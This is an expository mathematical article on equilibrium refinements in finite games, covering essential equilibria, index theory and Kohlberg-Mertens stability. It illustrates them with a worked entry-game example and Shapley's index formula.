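# Essential equilibria, the index and Kohlberg-Mertens stability in finite games

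## Finite games, Nash equilibria and two ways of perturbing a game

A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Many games have several. Some equilibria persist when the payoffs change slightly, or when the players run a small risk of choosing the wrong strategy by mistake, and others disappear. Since the 1960s game theorists have used such tests to distinguish between equilibria that sensible players could expect one another to follow and those that depend on an empty threat or an exact tie. In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens considered sets of equilibria instead of single ones, including sets they called stable, which survive every small mistake. Each connected set of equilibria also has an index, an integer defined using topology. Much of the later research concerns how closely the index and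 the tests agree.

### Games and their equilibria

In a finite game in normal form, each player i has a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function uᵢ, which assigns a number to every profile s = (s₁, …, sₙ) of one pure strategy per player. A two-player game can be written as a table with two payoffs in each cell. A mixed strategy σᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's pure strategies, and uᵢ extends to mixed strategies by taking expected values. A completely mixed strategy gives every pure strategy positive probability.

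A best reply is a strategy that maximises a player's payoff while the others keep to theirs. A profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best reply to the rest, or in symbols

uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every pure strategy sᵢ,

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i. Pure deviations are the only ones to check, because a mixture earns an average of what its parts earn. If each player's strategy is the only best reply, the equilibrium is strict.

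Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has an equilibrium. The proof takes a profile σ and computes what player i would gain from each pure strategy, gᵢ(sᵢ) = max(0, uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)). It then shifts probability towards the strategies with a gain:

σ′ᵢ(sᵢ) = [σᵢ(sᵢ) + gᵢ(sᵢ)] / [1 + the sum of all player i's gains].

This map is continuous and sends the set of mixed profiles into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. At a fixed point, the least profitable pure strategy that player i uses has no gain, so its probability can stay the same only if the denominator is 1, which means that all of player i's gains are zero. This holds for every player, so the profile is an equilibrium. Conversely, at an equilibrium all gains are zero, so the map leaves the profile unchanged. The equilibria are therefore exactly the fixed points, which is why a theory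 of robust fixed points is relevant to games.

The Nash equilibria of a finite game are the solutions to finitely many polynomial inequalities in the probabilities. The set of equilibria therefore has finitely many components, where a component is a maximal connected set of Nash equilibria. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, credits this observation to Kohlberg and Mertens.

### The entry game

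A component may contain one point or many. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Pahl and Pimienta, 2025) uses a small entry game that has both kinds. Player 1 first chooses Out or In. Out ends the game and pays each player 2. After In, the players move simultaneously, with player 1 choosing L or R and player 2 choosing ℓ or r. The pair (L, ℓ) pays 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, (R, r) pays 1 and 3, and the other two pairs pay both players 0. In the table below, L and R mean "In, then L" and "In, then R". Out appears only once because player 1's plan for what to do after In makes no difference if player 1 chooses Out.

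| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **L** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Let q be the probability of r. Player 1 gets 2 from Out, 3(1 − q) from L and q from R, so R is never a best reply. In an equilibrium where player 1 plays L with positive probability, player 2 strictly prefers ℓ, because R has probability zero and Out gives player 2 the same payoff in both columns. Then q = 0, so player 1 gets 3 from L and 2 from Out, and must play L with certainty. This equilibrium, (L, ℓ), is strict.

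If player 1 plays Out for certain, player 2 is indifferent, so the profile is an equilibrium exactly when player 1 cannot gain by switching to L, that is, when 3(1 − q) ≤ 2, or q ≥ 1/3. The set of equilibria therefore has two components, the point (L, ℓ) and the segment of profiles in which player 1 plays Out and player 2 plays r with probability between 1/3 and 1.

The segment exists because player 2 never gets to move. When equilibrium play leaves part of a tree unreached, behaviour there can usually vary within limits without affecting anyone's payoff. In the table, this appears as the repeated payoff pair in the top row. John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that a game has only finitely many equilibria for generic payoff tables, meaning all except a set of lower dimension. But van Damme warns that the theorem is of limited value for games that start as trees. The entry tree has five endpoints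 and so ten payoffs, while the table has twelve. The games with this tree therefore form a ten-dimensional subset of the twelve-dimensional space of tables. Since the theorem allows exceptions on a set of lower dimension, it may not apply to any of them.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson recovered part of the result in 1982 by showing that, for generic payoffs at the endpoints of a tree, the equilibria produce only finitely many outcomes (probability distributions over endpoints). The outcome changes continuously along a component, so each component must produce just one outcome, which is Out for the segment.

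### Refinements: perfect, proper and sequential equilibrium

Nash had already noticed that some equilibria look fragile. In one example from his 1951 paper, two players have two strategies each, and both earn 1 if both choose their first strategy and 0 otherwise. Both choosing their second strategy is an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone, and Nash labelled it "an example of instability".

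The problem with this equilibrium is that it uses a weakly dominated strategy. A strategy σᵢ weakly dominates sᵢ if uᵢ(σᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every pure profile s₋ᵢ of the other players, with strict inequality for at least one. An equilibrium is admissible if no player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium (1975) allows for mistakes by the players. In its normal-form version, σ is perfect if some sequence of completely mixed profiles converges to σ and each σᵢ is a best reply to every profile in the sequence. Hillas and Kohlberg note in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (1996) that in two-player games the perfect equilibria in this sense are exactly the admissible ones.

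*Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (Myerson, 1978) introduced proper equilibrium, which requires players to make worse mistakes with much smaller probability. A completely mixed profile σ is ε-proper if σᵢ(sᵢ) ≤ ε·σᵢ(tᵢ) whenever sᵢ earns strictly less than tᵢ against σ₋ᵢ. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero. Every finite game has a proper equilibrium. Every proper equilibrium is perfect, but a perfect equilibrium need not be proper.

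Sequential equilibrium, from Kreps and Wilson's 1982 paper, is defined on the game tree. An information set is a group of decision points that the player on the move cannot tell apart. A sequential equilibrium combines strategies with beliefs, which assign a probability to each point in every information set. At each information set, the player on the move must maximise expected payoff given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be limits of the conditional probabilities along some sequence of completely mixed strategies that converges to the equilibrium strategies.

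These definitions select quite different sets of equilibria in the entry game. The whole segment is admissible and therefore perfect, because of any two mixtures of ℓ and r, one does better against L and the other against R, so neither dominates. Only two points of the segment are proper, q = 3/4 and q = 1. If q is below 3/4, R is a worse mistake than L, because q < 3(1 − q). Player 1 then plays L by mistake far more often than R, so player 2 responds with ℓ and q must be 0, which is outside the segment. If q is above 3/4, R is the more common mistake, and q must be 1. At exactly 3/4 the two mistakes are equally bad, so they can occur in a ratio of three to one, which leaves player 2 indifferent and willing to keep q at 3/4.

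In the tree as described, the same two points are the sequential equilibria with outcome Out, since after In the players must play an equilibrium of the remaining game. If player 1 instead chooses among Out, L and R in a single step, every point of the segment becomes a sequential equilibrium, because player 2 may believe that L is three times as likely as R and nothing requires player 1's choice between L and R to be optimal in its own right. It is hard to see why the number of steps should matter. Proper equilibrium does better here, because a proper equilibrium of a normal form gives a sequential equilibrium in every tree with that normal form. Hillas and Kohlberg cite this theorem, which was proved in slightly different forms by van Damme and by Kohlberg and Mertens.

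### Perturbing payoffs and perturbing strategies

A perfect or proper equilibrium has to survive only one suitable sequence of mistakes. Surviving *every* small disturbance is a much stronger requirement, and there are two natural kinds of disturbance.

A payoff perturbation replaces the payoffs uᵢ with any u′ᵢ that differ from them by at most a small ε in each cell. Each entry may change independently, even where a game tree would force entries to be equal. A strategy perturbation fixes a small probability δᵢ > 0 and a completely mixed strategy τᵢ for each player. A player who intends the pure strategy sᵢ ends up playing (1 − δᵢ)sᵢ + δᵢτᵢ.

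Strategy perturbations are payoff perturbations of a special form. To see this, leave the strategy sets alone and move the mistakes into the table, so that each cell contains what the players would earn on average if they intended that cell:

u′ᵢ(s) = uᵢ((1 − δ₁)s₁ + δ₁τ₁, …, (1 − δₙ)sₙ + δₙτₙ).

For two players this expands to

u′ᵢ(s₁, s₂) = (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)uᵢ(s₁, s₂) + (1 − δ₁)δ₂uᵢ(s₁, τ₂) + δ₁(1 − δ₂)uᵢ(τ₁, s₂) + δ₁δ₂uᵢ(τ₁, τ₂).

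The weights on the last three terms add up to less than δ₁ + δ₂. If M is the gap between player i's highest and lowest payoffs, no entry for player i moves by more than (δ₁ + δ₂)M, so small mistakes change the payoffs only slightly. Anything that survives all small payoff perturbations must therefore survive all small strategy perturbations. This argument does not prove the converse, and strategy perturbations are a much smaller family. In the entry game, a strategy perturbation has five parameters (three for player 1's mistakes and two for player 2's), while a general payoff perturbation has twelve.

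Take the entry game again, and let τ₁ put probabilities a, b and c on Out, L and R. When player 1 intends Out, the formula gives

u′₂(Out, r) − u′₂(Out, ℓ) = δ₁(1 − δ₂)(3c − b).

The tie in the top row disappears unless b equals 3c. If player 1's mistakes are uniform, player 2 prefers r, and Out remains an equilibrium intention. If they favour L by more than three to one, player 2 prefers ℓ, and player 1 then prefers L to Out. Any intention to play L strengthens player 2's preference for ℓ, so no equilibrium remains near the segment. The strict equilibrium (L, ℓ) survives in both cases, as strict equilibria always do under small enough perturbations.

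### Equivalent games

A player's pure strategy is a duplicate if, whatever the other players do, it gives everyone the same payoffs as some mixture of that player's other pure strategies. Adding a duplicate to a game gives nobody a new option, because a player who can randomize can already play the mixture. Deleting every pure strategy that duplicates a mixture of those that remain produces the reduced normal form, which is unique up to the names of the strategies. Pahl and Pimienta define two games as equivalent if they have the same reduced normal form. Hillas and Kohlberg argue that equivalent games should have the same solutions, because a change that leaves every player's incentives alone cannot affect which behaviour the players have reason to follow.

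Proper equilibrium does not meet this requirement, as adding one row to the entry game shows. Let X be the even mixture of Out and L, with payoffs (5/2, 3/2) against ℓ and (1, 1) against r. In a completely mixed profile q is below 1, so player 1 gets more than 1 from X and less than 1 from R. An ε-proper profile therefore gives R at most ε times the probability of X. Player 2 prefers ℓ against both X, by 3/2 to 1, and L. For small ε, R is too unlikely to outweigh this preference, so q goes to zero as ε does. Both proper equilibria on the segment disappear, and (L, ℓ) is the only proper equilibrium of the enlarged game.

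Duplicates also matter for payoff perturbations. Once X has its own row, its payoffs can change independently of those in the rows for Out and L, so the larger table allows perturbations that the original did not.

Hillas and Kohlberg also make an informal argument against Out, for a game with nearly the same payoffs. If player 2 gets to move, player 1 has turned down a sure 2. Entering to play R could bring player 1 at most 1, so player 2 should conclude that player 1 is playing L, and answer with ℓ. Player 1, foreseeing this, should enter. By this reasoning Out is not self-enforcing, because a player who expected it would still have reason to deviate, even though Out is a Nash, perfect and (in the original table) proper equilibrium. In 1986 Kohlberg and Mertens asked which equilibria are self-enforcing, requiring that the answer not depend on how the game is written down, and whether every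 finite game has one.

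## Essential equilibria: robustness to small changes in payoffs

In 1962, Wu Wen-tsün and Jiang Jia-he called an equilibrium essential if every game with nearly the same payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. This test, which varies only the payoffs, came more than twenty years before Kohlberg and Mertens asked which equilibria are self-enforcing. One reason to use it is that a model's payoffs are at best approximate, so an equilibrium that depends on their exact values is a poor prediction.

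### The definition and its origin

The test needs a distance between games and a distance between profiles. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, takes the largest difference between corresponding payoffs and the largest difference between corresponding probabilities:

D(u, u′) = max |uᵢ(s) − u′ᵢ(s)| over all players i and pure profiles s,

d(σ, σ′) = max |σᵢ(sᵢ) − σ′ᵢ(sᵢ)| over all players i and pure strategies sᵢ.

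An equilibrium σ of the game u is essential if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every game u′ with D(u, u′) < δ has an equilibrium σ′ with d(σ, σ′) < ε. Pahl (2026) calls this property "payoff-robust" in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*.

Strict equilibria are essential because each player's strategy beats the alternatives by some margin, and payoff changes smaller than half the smallest margin cannot reverse the comparison. The equilibrium that Nash called unstable in 1951, in which both players choose their second strategy and earn 0 instead of 1, is not essential. Dán lowers the payoffs in that cell to a slightly negative number. Each player's first strategy is then strictly better whatever the other does, so the only remaining equilibrium is for both to choose it.

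Wu and Jiang took the idea from topology. In 1950 M. K. Fort had defined a fixed point p of a continuous map f as essential if, for every neighbourhood U of p, all continuous maps close enough to f have a fixed point in U. Kinoshita (1952), in *On essential components of the set of fixed points*, noted that some maps, such as the identity map on [0, 1], have no essential fixed point. The identity fixes every point of the interval, but for small δ > 0 the nearby map x ↦ (1 − δ)x fixes only 0, and x ↦ (1 − δ)x + δ fixes only 1, so none of the identity's fixed points is essential. According to Correa and Torres-Martínez (2012), in *Essential stability for large generalized games*, Fort proved that the maps whose fixed points are all essential are dense among the continuous maps, and that a map's only fixed point is always essential.

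### In almost every payoff table, all equilibria are essential

Wu and Jiang proved a similar theorem for games. Correa and Torres-Martínez describe it as a density result, meaning that every finite game has games arbitrarily close to it whose equilibria are all essential. Dán states it more strongly, saying that almost all finite games have only essential equilibria, and sketches a proof that applies Fort's theorem to Nash's map. Density among all continuous maps is not quite enough for this proof, because the essential map that Fort's theorem guarantees near a Nash map may not come from any game. The argument does work in the space of games.

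For almost every payoff table, every equilibrium is essential. To prove this, for each positive integer k we cover the set of mixed profiles with finitely many closed cubes of width 1/k. For each cube B, the tables that have an equilibrium in B form a closed set, because a limit of equilibria of converging games is an equilibrium of the limiting game. Polynomial inequalities describe this set, so its boundary has lower dimension than the space of tables and therefore has volume zero. There are only countably many of these boundaries, so almost every table lies on none of them. If σ is an equilibrium of such a table, then for each k it lies in some cube B of width 1/k, and the table is in the interior of the set belonging to B. All close enough tables therefore also have an equilibrium in B, within 1/k of σ. Since this holds for every k, σ is essential.

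*Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* (Yu, 1999) extends the theorem to models in which the strategy sets can vary along with the payoffs. There, "most" is meant in the topological sense that the exceptions form a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

### Essential equilibria are perfect, but not conversely

Every essential equilibrium is perfect, as Pahl mentions in a footnote. The proof uses the fact that a small strategy perturbation is also a small payoff perturbation.

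Let σ be an essential equilibrium. Choose any completely mixed profile τ and mistake probabilities δₖ that converge to zero. In the k-th perturbed game, each player i plays τᵢ instead of the intended strategy with probability δₖ. The payoffs of these games converge to the original payoffs, so the games have equilibria σᵏ that converge to σ. When the players intend σᵏ, they actually play ρᵏ = (1 − δₖ)σᵏ + δₖτ, which is completely mixed and also converges to σ. Players cannot control their own mistakes, so each σᵢᵏ must be a best reply to what the others actually play. For large k, σᵢᵏ gives positive probability to every pure strategy that σᵢ uses, so all of those pure strategies, and therefore σᵢ, are best replies to ρᵏ. Hence σ is perfect, with the profiles ρᵏ as the required sequence.

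The choice of τ made no difference, so an essential equilibrium in fact survives every kind of small mistake. Surviving every kind of small mistake does not make an equilibrium essential, however. Pahl studies a three-player game, due to E. Solan and O. N. Solan, that shows why. Arrange the players in a circle and let each choose a or b. Choosing b always pays 0. The payoff from a depends on the other two players:

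| Next player | Remaining player | Payoff from a |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1 |
| b | b | 1 |
| a | b | 3 |
| b | a | −5 |

If everyone mixes evenly, the expected payoff from a is 0, so this is an equilibrium. It is completely mixed, so no strategy is a worse mistake than any other, which makes it proper. It also survives every small strategy perturbation, because the players can adjust their intended strategies so that, with mistakes included, they still play a and b equally often.

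Now write xᵢ for the amount by which player i's probability of a exceeds 1/2. Player 1's expected payoff from a is 4(x₂ − x₃ + x₂x₃), and the other two expressions follow by going round the circle. Add a small amount 4η > 0 to every player's payoff from a. In a completely mixed equilibrium player 1 must be indifferent, so x₂ − x₃ + x₂x₃ = −η, which rearranges to

x₂ − x₃ = −(x₃² + η)/(1 + x₃).

The right-hand side is negative, so x₂ < x₃. The same calculation for players 2 and 3 gives x₃ < x₁ and x₁ < x₂, which is a contradiction. So no completely mixed equilibrium remains, however small η is. Every profile close to the even mixture is completely mixed, so no equilibrium remains near the original one. The original equilibrium is therefore not essential, although no small mistake can remove it.

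### Essential sets and components

Some games have no essential equilibrium. The simplest has one player and two strategies, T and B, both with payoff 0. Every mixture is an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a segment from T to B. If T's payoff rises slightly, T becomes the only equilibrium, so no other point is essential. If B's payoff rises instead, B becomes the only equilibrium, so T is not essential either. Both gains are zero at every mixture, so Nash's map is the identity map on an interval, which is Kinoshita's example again.

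The pair {T, B} is robust, because at least one of the two strategies remains optimal however their payoffs change. This suggests extending the definition to sets. A closed set S of equilibria is essential if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every game within δ of the original has an equilibrium within ε of some point of S. Both {T, B} and the whole segment meet this condition.

The set of all equilibria of a game is always essential, because every perturbed game has an equilibrium, and as the perturbation shrinks these equilibria can accumulate only at equilibria of the original game. Adding equilibria to an essential set keeps it essential, so the interesting question is how small an essential set can be. A component of the set of equilibria is a natural candidate, and Kinoshita proved in effect that every game has an essential component.

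The theorem concerns continuous maps. A component of fixed points is topologically essential if every sufficiently close map has a fixed point near it, whether or not that map comes from a game. Kinoshita's argument is simplest when a map f of the set of mixed profiles into itself has finitely many components of fixed points, as Nash's map does:

1. Suppose that no component is topologically essential. Then one can surround the components with disjoint neighbourhoods Vⱼ such that, for each j, some maps arbitrarily close to f have no fixed point in Vⱼ.
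2. Choose a smaller neighbourhood Wⱼ inside each Vⱼ. Outside the Wⱼ, f has no fixed points, so it moves every point by more than some α > 0.
3. For each j, pick a map gⱼ within α of f that has no fixed point in Vⱼ. Build a new map that equals gⱼ on Wⱼ, equals f outside all the Vⱼ, and changes gradually from one to the other in between.
4. In the region between, the new map differs from f by less than α, so it still moves every point. It therefore has no fixed point anywhere, which contradicts Brouwer's theorem.

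Small changes in payoffs change Nash's map only slightly, so a component of equilibria that is topologically essential for the map is also essential in the game. Correa and Torres-Martínez list a 1963 paper by Jiang among the works on essential components of equilibria. In 1953 Barrett O'Neill had already related topological essentiality to the index, which is zero exactly when there are maps arbitrarily close to the original with no fixed point near the component.

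A closed essential set S contains at least one perfect equilibrium. As players' mistakes shrink to zero, the games with those mistakes have equilibria that approach S. A subsequence of these equilibria converges to a point of S, which is a perfect equilibrium by the earlier argument.

### The entry game and other games with a tree

In the entry game, (L, ℓ) is strict and therefore essential. Both players would lose 1 by deviating alone, so it survives any change of less than 1/2 in each payoff. The other component is the segment in which player 1 plays Out and player 2 plays r with probability at least 1/3. To test it, add ε > 0 to player 2's payoff at (Out, ℓ):

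| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 + ε | 2, 2 |
| **L** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

R is still never a best reply for player 1, since it gives at most 1 and Out gives 2. Against Out, L or any mixture of them, player 2 now strictly prefers ℓ, and player 1's only best reply to ℓ is L. So (L, ℓ) is the perturbed game's only equilibrium, however small ε is. The Out component is therefore not essential, and neither is any set of equilibria inside it. Adding ε at (Out, r) instead would have made (Out, r) a strict equilibrium, but a set is essential only if every small change in payoffs leaves an equilibrium near it.

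Like Harsanyi's theorem, the theorem of Wu and Jiang gives little help with games that start as trees. The repeated payoffs in the Out row put the entry game in the exceptional set, and changing the payoffs at the endpoints of the tree does not remove it from that set. Suppose that each of those ten payoffs changes by up to 1/4 in either direction. Out still always beats R, a component with outcome Out still exists, and player 2 still gets the same payoff from ℓ and r against Out. A further change at (Out, ℓ) alone removes the component, as before. Every game with this tree and payoffs within 1/4 of the original ones therefore has inessential equilibria.

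The case against Out does not depend on treating the tree's payoffs as wrong. One could object that the test is unfair to Out because it makes player 2's payoff after Out depend on a move that player 2 never gets to make, which no choice of payoffs for the tree can do. If only endpoint payoffs can change, the Out component survives. But mistakes by player 1 that favour L by more than three to one break the tie in the same way. Changing the payoff at (Out, ℓ) is a convenient way to represent what player 2 then gains from ℓ.

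### Duplicate strategies can destroy essentiality

In the one-player game {T, B} is essential, but only because the payoff table has two rows. If we add a third pure strategy M, which means tossing a fair coin to choose between T and B, it also pays 0 and is a duplicate, but its payoff can now change independently. If it rises slightly, M becomes the unique optimum. M is equivalent to playing T and B with probability 1/2 each, which is not close to either, so {T, B} is not essential in the equivalent game with three rows.

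The same method shows that no closed set of equilibria smaller than the full segment is robust. A closed set that leaves out some mixture also leaves out all mixtures close to it. If we add the missing mixture as a pure strategy (unless it is T or B, which are already pure strategies) and raise its payoff, the only optimum is at some distance from the set. The full segment remains robust after any such addition, because whatever strategy becomes optimal is still equivalent to a mixture of T and B.

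Duplicates therefore bring payoff perturbations closer to the arbitrary perturbations of maps that Fort and Kinoshita considered. The map x ↦ (1 − δ)x + δ/2 is close to the identity and has 1/2 as its only fixed point, so the set {0, 1} is not topologically essential. No payoff change in the two-row game leaves 1/2 as the only equilibrium, but with M in the table, changing one payoff can do this. McLennan, in *Selected Topics in the Theory of Fixed Points*, accordingly finds "a definite, though obscure, place" for the Kohlberg-Mertens concepts in the theory of essential sets. In 1986 Kohlberg and Mertens gave their own example showing that essentiality depends on how the game is written, and they required hyperstable sets to be essential in every equivalent game.

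## The index of an equilibrium component and how to compute it

The index of an equilibrium component is an integer that stays the same in all equivalent games. If it is not zero, the component is essential in every one of them. Calculating the index can therefore establish this without a direct check, which would mean examining infinitely many payoff tables.

### The sign of a fixed point

The index is easiest to see for a smooth function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself, the case McLennan (2016) uses to introduce it in *The Index +1 Principle*. Let d(x) = x − f(x) be the displacement, which is zero exactly at the fixed points. A fixed point has index +1 if the slope of d is positive there and −1 if it is negative. An index of +1 means that the graph of f crosses the diagonal from above to below. If neither endpoint is fixed, the graph starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so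 it crosses from above to below one more time than from below to above, and the indices add up to +1. A fixed point where the graph touches the diagonal without crossing it has index 0. Shifting f slightly one way removes such a fixed point, and shifting it the other way produces two fixed points with indices +1 and −1.

The same idea works for games, in more dimensions. Let f be Nash's map, which takes a mixed strategy profile σ and shifts each player's probabilities towards the pure strategies that would give that player a higher payoff. Each player's probabilities add up to 1, so we drop one of them as redundant. The displacement σ − f(σ) then has one entry for each remaining probability, so its partial derivatives form a square matrix, the Jacobian. If the determinant of the Jacobian at an equilibrium is not zero, the index of that equilibrium is the determinant's sign, +1 or −1.

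Nash's map is awkward to differentiate just where the derivative matters. Each gain is the larger of 0 and a payoff difference, so it has a kink where that difference is zero, as it is at an equilibrium for every strategy in use. For an isolated, completely mixed equilibrium, Pahl uses payoff differences instead. Choose a reference strategy sᵢ⁰ for each player, and for every other pure strategy sᵢ let

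D(sᵢ) = uᵢ(sᵢ⁰, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

All these differences are zero at the equilibrium because a player who uses every pure strategy must be indifferent among them. Pahl continuously deforms Nash's map into a map whose displacement is D, and no other fixed point appears near the equilibrium during the deformation. Such a deformation preserves the index, so the Jacobian of D gives the right sign.

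Take the subgame of the entry game that the players reach after In. Let w be the probability of R and q the probability of r, with L and ℓ as the reference strategies. Then

D₁ = 3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q,

D₂ = (1 − w) − 3w = 1 − 4w.

D₁ and D₂ are both zero at w = 1/4 and q = 3/4, the subgame's mixed equilibrium. D₁ does not depend on w, and D₂ does not depend on q, so the rows of the Jacobian are (0, −4) and (−4, 0). The determinant is 0 · 0 − (−4)(−4) = −16, and the index is −1. The off-diagonal entries have the same sign because a higher probability of r makes R more attractive, and vice versa. In matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch, these entries have opposite signs and the index is +1.

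An equilibrium is regular if every unused pure strategy is strictly worse than the strategies in use and the Jacobian of the game that remains after deleting the unused strategies has a nonzero determinant. For generic payoff tables, every equilibrium is regular.

### From single equilibria to components

The Out component of the entry game is a segment, so none of its equilibria is isolated and we cannot use the Jacobian to compute its index. The general definition uses the displacement around a component, which we can picture as an arrow σ − f(σ) at each profile. If there are only two free probabilities, we draw a loop around the component that neither meets nor encloses any other equilibrium. The index is the number of anticlockwise turns the arrow makes as we go once anticlockwise around the loop, with clockwise turns counted as negative. In more dimensions a sphere replaces the loop,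 and the index is the number of times the arrows wrap around it. If the component reaches the edge of the set of profiles, we extend f beyond the edge by giving each outside point the value of f at the nearest profile.

A small enough change in payoffs turns the arrows on the loop only slightly and leaves none of them zero. The number of turns is an integer, so it cannot change. We can therefore compute the index by perturbing the payoffs generically, finding the regular equilibria that remain near the component, and adding up their signs. Every sufficiently small generic perturbation gives the same total, and if one of them leaves no equilibrium nearby, the total is 0.

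### Why the choice of map does not matter

DeMichelis and Germano proved in 2000 that the index does not depend on Nash's particular formula. Any map gives the same index if it varies continuously with both the payoffs and σ and if, for every game, its fixed points are the equilibria. The condition covers all games because a map for one game alone could have the same fixed points but different indices. In the one-dimensional picture, with three fixed points of index +1, −1 and +1, one could bend the graph so that it only touches the diagonal at the second and third, which would change their indices to 0.

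There is also a way to define the same integer without a fixed-point map. Govindan and Wilson, in *Characterization of Hyperstability*, start from a map that Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced in 1993. Let U(σ) list the payoff that each pure strategy would earn against σ. Add these payoffs to the probabilities in σ, and let r take the resulting list of numbers to the nearest profile of mixed strategies. The equilibria are exactly the profiles with r(σ + U(σ)) = σ. Performing the two steps in the other order, starting from a list z, does not affect the index, and the displacement becomes

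g(z) = z − r(z) − U(r(z)).

The numbers in g(z) can be read as bonuses, fixed amounts that a player receives for using a pure strategy whatever the others do. With the bonuses included, the payoffs against r(z) are U(r(z)) + g(z) = z − r(z). Because r(z) is the nearest profile to z, no strategy earns more than r(z) at these payoffs, so r(z) is an equilibrium of the game with bonuses g(z). Conversely, each equilibrium σ of a game with bonuses g comes from exactly one list, z = σ + U(σ) + g. The displacement therefore maps each pair of a game and one of its equilibria to the game. Its index counts, with signs, how often the equilibria near a component cover the neighbouring games, a count that topologists call the degree.

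von Schemde, in *A Geometric-Combinatorial Approach to Index and Stability in Bimatrix Games*, draws the picture for a family of games with one parameter t. Both players earn 1 − t if both choose their first strategy, t if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. For t between 0 and 1, the first strategy has probability 1, t or 0 in equilibrium. For t < 0 only the equilibrium with probability 1 remains, and for t > 1 only the one with probability 0. Plotted against t, the equilibria form a Z. Along the upper and lower strokes t increases, which corresponds to index +1, and along the diagonal stroke it decreases, which corresponds to −1.

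The corners of the Z have index 0. At t = 0 the game is Nash's 1951 example, and the corner is the equilibrium he called unstable, in which both players choose their second strategy. Lowering t slightly removes this equilibrium, as Dán's perturbation did. Raising t slightly splits it into a strict equilibrium with index +1 and a mixed one with index −1.

### Rules for working with the index

Most indices can be found without drawing arrows or differentiating anything, by using the following facts.

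1. The indices of all the components of a game add up to +1.
2. A strict equilibrium has index +1.
3. If a neighbourhood of a component has no other equilibria in it or on its boundary, then in every close enough game the indices of the components inside the neighbourhood add up to the original index.
4. Adding or deleting a duplicate strategy does not change the index.
5. Deleting a pure strategy does not change the index of a component if the strategy is strictly worse than a best reply at every equilibrium in that component.

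The indices of the equilibrium components sum to +1 because the set of mixed profiles is convex. We can continuously deform any map f of this set into itself to a constant map by moving every value f(σ) in a straight line towards a single interior profile c. No fixed points cross the boundary of the set during the deformation, so the sum does not change. The constant map's only fixed point is c, and the Jacobian of its displacement σ − c is the identity matrix, which has determinant 1, so c has index +1. Since regular equilibria have index +1 or −1, a game in which all equilibria are regular must have an odd number of them.

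The rule for strict equilibria follows from the last one. Every pure strategy not used in a strict equilibrium is a strictly worse reply to it, and deleting all these strategies leaves a game with a single profile, whose index must be +1.

The words "at every equilibrium" in the last rule are necessary. In the entry game, R is strictly worse than Out along the whole Out component, so we may delete R. L is strictly worse than Out at every point of the component except q = 1/3, where it ties with Out. If we deleted L as well, Out would strictly dominate R, player 2 could choose any mixture, and the resulting segment would be the only component, with index +1 instead of the correct value of 0.

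### Shapley's formula for two players

In two-player games the sign can be read directly from the payoff table. Shapley published the formula in 1974, and von Schemde reverses Shapley's sign so that strict equilibria have index +1. The game must be nondegenerate, which means that no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than the number of pure strategies it uses. In equilibrium both players then use the same number k of pure strategies. Let A′ and B′ be the k × k tables of the two players' payoffs from those strategies. If all payoffs are positive,

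index = (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ × the sign of (det A′ · det B′).

We can always make the payoffs positive by adding a constant. This doesn't change the equilibria, but it may change the sign of a determinant. If player 1's equilibrium payoff is v, adding c to every entry of A′ multiplies its determinant by 1 + c/v. This factor is positive when c and v are, so the determinants already have the right signs if both equilibrium payoffs are positive, even if the table contains zeros.

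In the subgame of the entry game, the mixed equilibrium has k = 2, det A′ = 3 · 1 and det B′ = 1 · 3, so its index is −1, as before. The two strict equilibria, (L, ℓ) and (R, r), each have index +1, so the sum is +1, as required.

A larger coordination game shows that mixed equilibria need not have index −1. Each player has three strategies, and both earn 10 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. There is one equilibrium for each nonempty set of strategies, in which both players mix evenly over that set. The determinants are always positive, so the index depends only on k. The three pure equilibria have index +1, the three that mix two strategies have −1, and the one that mixes all three has +1.

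Shapley became interested in the sign through the Lemke-Howson algorithm, which finds an equilibrium of a two-player game by following a path. The algorithm's paths pair equilibria of opposite index, except for one path that starts at an artificial point where every strategy has probability zero. The equilibrium at the other end of that path is unpaired and has index +1, so the indices sum to +1 and the number of equilibria is odd.

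### The entry game

In the full entry game, (L, ℓ) is a strict equilibrium, so its index is +1. The only other component is the Out segment, which has index 0 because the indices of all components sum to +1. Pahl and Pimienta give the same values.

Perturbation leads to the same answer. Adding ε to player 2's payoff at (Out, ℓ) left no equilibrium near the segment, which gives a total of 0 at once. Adding ε at (Out, r) instead leaves two. One is (Out, r) itself, now strict, with index +1. In the other, player 1 plays L with probability ε/(1 + ε) and Out otherwise, while player 2 plays r with probability 1/3. R is strictly worse there, so we delete it, and the tables for Out and L against ℓ and r are

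| | Player 1: ℓ | Player 1: r | Player 2: ℓ | Player 2: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 + ε |
| **L** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The determinants are 2 · 0 − 2 · 3 = −6 and 2 · 0 − (2 + ε) · 1 = −(2 + ε). Their product is positive and k = 2, so the index is −1. The total is again 0.

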